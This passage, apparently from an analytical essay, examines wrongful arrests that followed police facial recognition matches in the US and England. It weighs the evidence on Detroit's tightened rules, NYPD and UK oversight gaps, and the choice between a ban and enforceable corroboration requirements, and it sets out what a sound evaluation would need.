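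The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) provides the broadest evidence. It identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases in which the technology had led to arrests. The records from 17 of the 40 lacked the detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

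The reporters counted departments, so 65% (15 of 23) is not the share of arrests in which police ignored the rule. A department is among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or fifty, so the finding doesn't show whether police ignore the rule rarely or often. Suppose each of the 23 had made 100 arrests after a match, and each arrest had a 1% chance of lacking other evidence. The chance that a department made at least one such arrest would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so we would expect about 15 of the 23 to have done so. We would also expect about 15 if each had made only ten arrests and each arrest had a 10% chance of lacking other evidence.

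The 23 departments are not a random sample either, because they kept detailed records and agreed to hand them over. The share of all 75 departments that had ever made an uncorroborated arrest could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 52 had, to 89%, if all of them had.

Not every uncorroborated arrest is wrongful. Police in Florence, Kentucky, where the detective in the Osorio case worked, had made four such arrests. One of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published its story. But a guilty plea is not conclusive. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the ACLU of Michigan, told Fortune (2024) that people charged after a match and a lineup often face "significant pressure to plead guilty".

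In one of the Post's cases, a written warning did not prevent a wrongful arrest. Two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis in December 2020. Detectives eventually ran a blurry image of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask through facial recognition software, which returned Christopher Gatlin as a possible match. The city's policy warned that results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The detectives showed a lineup to Feldman, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer suggested that he imagine the men in a stocking cap. That choice was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

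Official inspections have since found similar gaps elsewhere. New York's police watchdog issued a report in November 2026, after a complaint set out in the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were logged as not reviewed by a supervisor. The written requirement was ambiguous, so some of these may not have been breaches. Authorised units also failed to document whether a second analyst had checked a match, so an auditor cannot tell whether the check was skipped or simply not recorded.

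British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, which compare a recorded image with a database. Their inspectorate found that investigators did not always corroborate possible matches before acting on them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a government survey published alongside the inspection, roughly a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true share could be quite different. The inspectors also found that some officers had treated the software's scores as entirely accurate, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance.

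### Detroit's three sets of rules

Detroit is the best place to look for an effect on arrests because its police tightened their rules repeatedly and published some figures. They bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. Their first policy, in 2019, limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and barred arrests based on a match alone, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site.

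Detroit's policy did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, because a witness had also picked her from a lineup. Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 is a less clear test, because the software search may have come before the policy and the arrest after it. The software misidentified him in 2019, and the department told Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* that it wrote its specific policy "following the incident".

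When Woodruff sued, the ACLU pointed out that hers was the third known allegation of this kind against Detroit's police in three years. In August 2023 the police chief, James White, blamed detectives' handling of the lineup and announced new rules, according to Biometric Update. Detectives would need evidence, apart from the technology, that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. The Williams settlement followed in June 2024, with stricter terms that a court can enforce.

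The table combines BridgeDetroit's figures with those in Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

| Year | Main rules in force | Searches | Known wrongful arrests after a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2019 policy | 115 | Robert Williams |
| 2021 | 2019 policy | 136 | None |
| 2023 | 2019 policy, tightened in August | 100 | Porcha Woodruff |
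| 2024 | August 2023 rules, then the settlement | 28 | None confirmed, one disputed |
| 2025 | Settlement | 9 | None |

The disputed case is LaDonna Crutchfield's. Police arrested her at home in January 2024 over an attempted murder, and she says in a lawsuit that facial recognition led them to her (FOX 2 Detroit, *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*). A city representative denied that police had used facial recognition (Mahoning Matters, *Facial recognition falsely IDs mom as attempted murder suspect in Michigan*).

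Detroit's facial recognition searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, and leads fell even further. In 2020, about 60% of searches produced a possible match, or roughly 69 leads. By 28 December 2025, the nine searches run that year had produced one lead, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). Police therefore now have far fewer chances to arrest the wrong person because of a false match.

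The department credits the settlement's rules for the decline. Those rules probably caused much of it, but the 2024 figure covers the whole year, so some of the decline may have come before the settlement, from the August 2023 rules or the publicity about Woodruff. Detroit also stopped paying for its own software after 2022 and now relies on the state police's system. That change alone can't explain the decline, since detectives still requested 100 searches in 2023.

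It is much harder to tell whether each remaining search is safer. Detroit averaged 117 searches a year across the three pre-2024 years with figures, and at that pace it would have run about 600 from 2019 to 2023. Three known wrongful arrests in 600 searches is one in 200. At that rate, there would have been an 83% chance of no wrongful arrests in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025, even if the new rules had made no individual search safer.

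Counting by year gives a similar result. Three cases in five years is 0.6 a year. If cases had continued at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none between the settlement and April 2026 would still have been about one in three. Detroit would need roughly five years without a case for that chance to fall to about 5%, and the court can enforce the settlement for only four. Departments also tend to adopt strict rules after a run of scandals, when the number of cases is unusually high and likely to fall anyway.

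### The audit and the missing arrest figures

The number of searches is only a proxy for the number of wrongful arrests. The Detroit police told BridgeDetroit that they had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or a conviction. Their weekly report lists the crime, the source of the image, and the race and gender of the person in it, but not arrests. It also states that none of the 2025 searches violated policy, but this covers only whether police were allowed to run the search, not whether detectives found other evidence afterwards.

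The settlement required an audit of past cases, which should have filled part of this gap. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) gave the department 180 days to complete an audit of both arrests and warrants up to 10 August 2023. For each one, auditors had to establish whether police had held a lineup and list any independent evidence in a written log.

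In April 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that the department had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary. The auditors had to identify the arrests to do this work, so the department should have arrest figures for at least the years they audited. Publishing the log would show what share of the arrests lacked other evidence, which the Post's investigation couldn't establish. It would also provide a baseline for judging the new rules.

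### How many wrongful arrests are known?

Yu and Wessler's list of 14 wrongful arrests, published in April 2026, does not include those of Alain Vizcay Osorio or a Florida man called "Nick". *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported Nick's arrest by Jacksonville officers that September. These two cases bring the total to 16.

Including Jason Vernau's arrest would bring the total to 17. Miami police arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the bank's investigator sent them the wrong video clip. The clip showed Vernau, who had been in the bank that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The Post counts his case although the software recognised him correctly. A more accurate algorithm would therefore not have exposed the mistake, but checking the time of his transaction would have.

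The known total of wrongful arrests has roughly doubled in less than two years, from the eight the Post knew of in January 2025, but part of the increase comes from older arrests. Seven of the 14 people on the ACLU's list were not among the Post's eight, and police had arrested four of those seven before the Post published. The list has between one and three arrests in each year from 2019 to 2025. It shows no national decline as more departments and states adopted rules, but cases take so long to surface that it could not be expected to show one. Kimberlee Williams, for example, went to jail in June 2021, and her case was added to the list almost five years later. The list has no Maryland arrest since the state's law took effect in October 2024, but because of the same delay, this is not yet strong evidence that the law has worked.

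The true number is almost certainly higher. When the Post published, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition, and police paperwork often said only that somebody "has been identified". Defendants who don't know about a search cannot report that it went wrong. Cases that prosecutors drop may also vanish from the record. A judge ordered the case against "Nick" expunged, which protects him from a false accusation but also removes evidence of the error.

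The ACLU's national list of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition may be incomplete. It has one case from New York, that of Trevis Williams. In The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the Legal Aid Society, which provides defence lawyers in New York, says it has seen seven in five years. If the other six are genuine, the national total is at least 23. It could be higher, because the society represents only some of the people arrested in one city.

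The count could also be too high, since many entries rest on lawsuits that no court has decided. Nor can an error rate be calculated by comparing the 14 cases in seven years with the 26,000 analyses that one New York unit carried out in 2025, because the cases include only mistakes that became public, while the analyses are a full count of searches. Defenders of the technology can still point out that 14 is a small number beside 26,000.

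### No policy in Reno, two reviewers in England

In September 2023, a facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department.

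The sergeant's fingerprint check was a good choice because it didn't depend on how a face looks, so it was unlikely to repeat the software's mistake. But he ordered the arrest first, and Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs. Reno had no policy on facial recognition, and Jager testified that its officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. He also testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none. He has since had training and says he would not do the same again. In March a judge let Killinger add the city to his lawsuit, which alleges that poor training led to thousands of unlawful arrests.

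English police had much more guidance when they arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes. *Police use of facial recognition* describes a two-stage process in which a trained operator passes a match to the investigating officer, who reviews it and considers all the available evidence. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould, gives Choudhury's side. Choudhury lived about 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him more than four years earlier. Thames Valley Police asked another force to detain him, and he spent almost ten hours in custody before the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the picture.

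These two cases cannot show whether guidance reduces mistakes. Even a good system would make a few errors in 300,000 searches a year, and nobody knows how many of Reno's arrests were wrong. Choudhury's case does show a gap in the English process. Both reviewers look at the faces, and an officer can consider the "available" evidence without looking for more, such as evidence of where the suspect was that day.

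Choudhury's case also suggests that officers could visit a suspect at home before seeking an arrest. His interviewers cleared him soon after meeting him, as the Detroit detective did when she saw Porcha Woodruff. A home visit would often reveal the same kind of mistake before an arrest. It might also warn a guilty person, but that risk matters much less for an offence such as sleeping in a casino than for murder, where it is a serious drawback.

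### A ban, or rules with consequences

The ACLU and EFF think this record justifies a ban on police use of facial recognition. They argue that departments have had warnings and policies for years and still arrest people without looking for other evidence. EFF cites an assistant police chief in Miami who told Congress that "matches are treated like an anonymous tip". His department arrested Vernau. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the drop in Detroit's searches but told BridgeDetroit that there should be none.

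Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* accepts most of the same facts but blames officers who skip steps. On this view, better rules could fix the problem. EFF would want a ban even if the software were perfect, because police could use it to identify everyone at a protest, and no corroboration requirement can address that objection.

For preventing wrongful arrests, a ban has the advantage of being easier to audit than a rule requiring corroboration. Any search in the log is a breach, so an auditor need not judge whether a detective's other evidence was good enough. But officers can evade bans too. The Online News Association's *Arrested by AI* reports that the Post's reporters found police in Austin and San Francisco had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Those searches would not appear in their own departments'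 logs. A ban also doesn't undo earlier searches. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police no longer use the technology, but cases that involved it remain in the courts.

Police would also lose some correct leads under a ban. The British government's guide describes several, including one that pointed to a man who attacked a bus driver with a knife. But these cases do not show how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway, and the inspectorate found that British forces generally could not demonstrate that the technology had improved their performance. Neither side can therefore quantify the benefits or harms of a ban.

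The alternative is to keep the technology and attach consequences to misusing it. Some of the possible measures have a better record than others.

Sign-off by a supervisor looks weak on its own. It did not protect Woodruff, and judging by New York's records, supervisors may often skip it. Disclosure gives the defence a chance to find the mistake. Gatlin's lawyer saw facial recognition mentioned in his police report and built much of her challenge on it, though she had never dealt with the technology before. After watching a video of the lineup, the judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges. Suppressing the evidence worked, but only after Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, and it does not help people who plead guilty before a hearing.

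The most suggestive evidence is for the effect of liability, or the fear of it. Detroit's 2019 policy already threatened officers with dismissal, yet facial recognition searches stayed above 100 a year in 2020 and 2021. They fell sharply after three lawsuits and an agreement that the other side can enforce in court. The later rules were also more specific about what detectives must find, and the ACLU of Maryland wants similar detail in that state's rules. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that Kimberlee Williams is also asking for a ban on police relying on searches by outsiders. A similar rule in Reno would have covered the casino's match.

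On this evidence, a specific rule that an outsider can enforce is more likely to reduce wrongful arrests than a warning that a match is only a lead. The case for going further, from Detroit's nine searches to none, depends on how much those nine help solve crimes, which Detroit has not measured.

### What a sound evaluation would need

An evaluation would have to start with a record of every search, including those that produced no useful lead. Each record should show what the reviewer decided, what other evidence the detective found and when, whether police held a lineup or made an arrest, and how the case ended. The dates matter because evidence found after an arrest could not have justified it. Detectives should also record every lead they drop and why, because there is otherwise almost no record of the wrongful arrests a rule prevents.

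Reviewers from outside the department should then examine a random sample of the arrests, including those in dropped cases, to judge how many were of innocent people. If they waited for lawsuits instead, they would miss most of the mistakes and learn of the rest years late. They would need lawful access to sealed and expunged files.

An evaluation would also need a fair comparison. A state could introduce the rule in all its departments over two years, in a random order, and compare departments that have it with those still waiting. No department would miss out permanently. Comparing departments that already have a rule with those that don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Michigan would be well placed to try the staggered introduction, since its state police already run searches for many local forces. The evaluation should count unsolved crimes as well as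 wrongful arrests, and check whether detectives have switched to another weak method, such as asking colleagues whether they recognise a face.

A study comparing wrongful arrests with and without the rule would have to be large. Suppose 2% of arrests that follow a match are wrongful and the rule halves this to 1%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 arrests under the rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detroit, which had one lead in 2025, could never provide that many arrests. New York might, and so might England's police forces together.

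Compliance with these rules is much easier to measure than their effect on wrongful arrests. If the share of arrests with independent evidence on file rose from 50% to 90%, a sample of about 20 arrests from before the change and 20 from after would usually be enough to detect it. New York moved toward measuring compliance with a 2025 local law that requires annual audits of its police department's facial recognition. The most important thing for an audit to check is whether the detective had found other evidence before making the arrest, which a supervisor's signature alone doesn't show.
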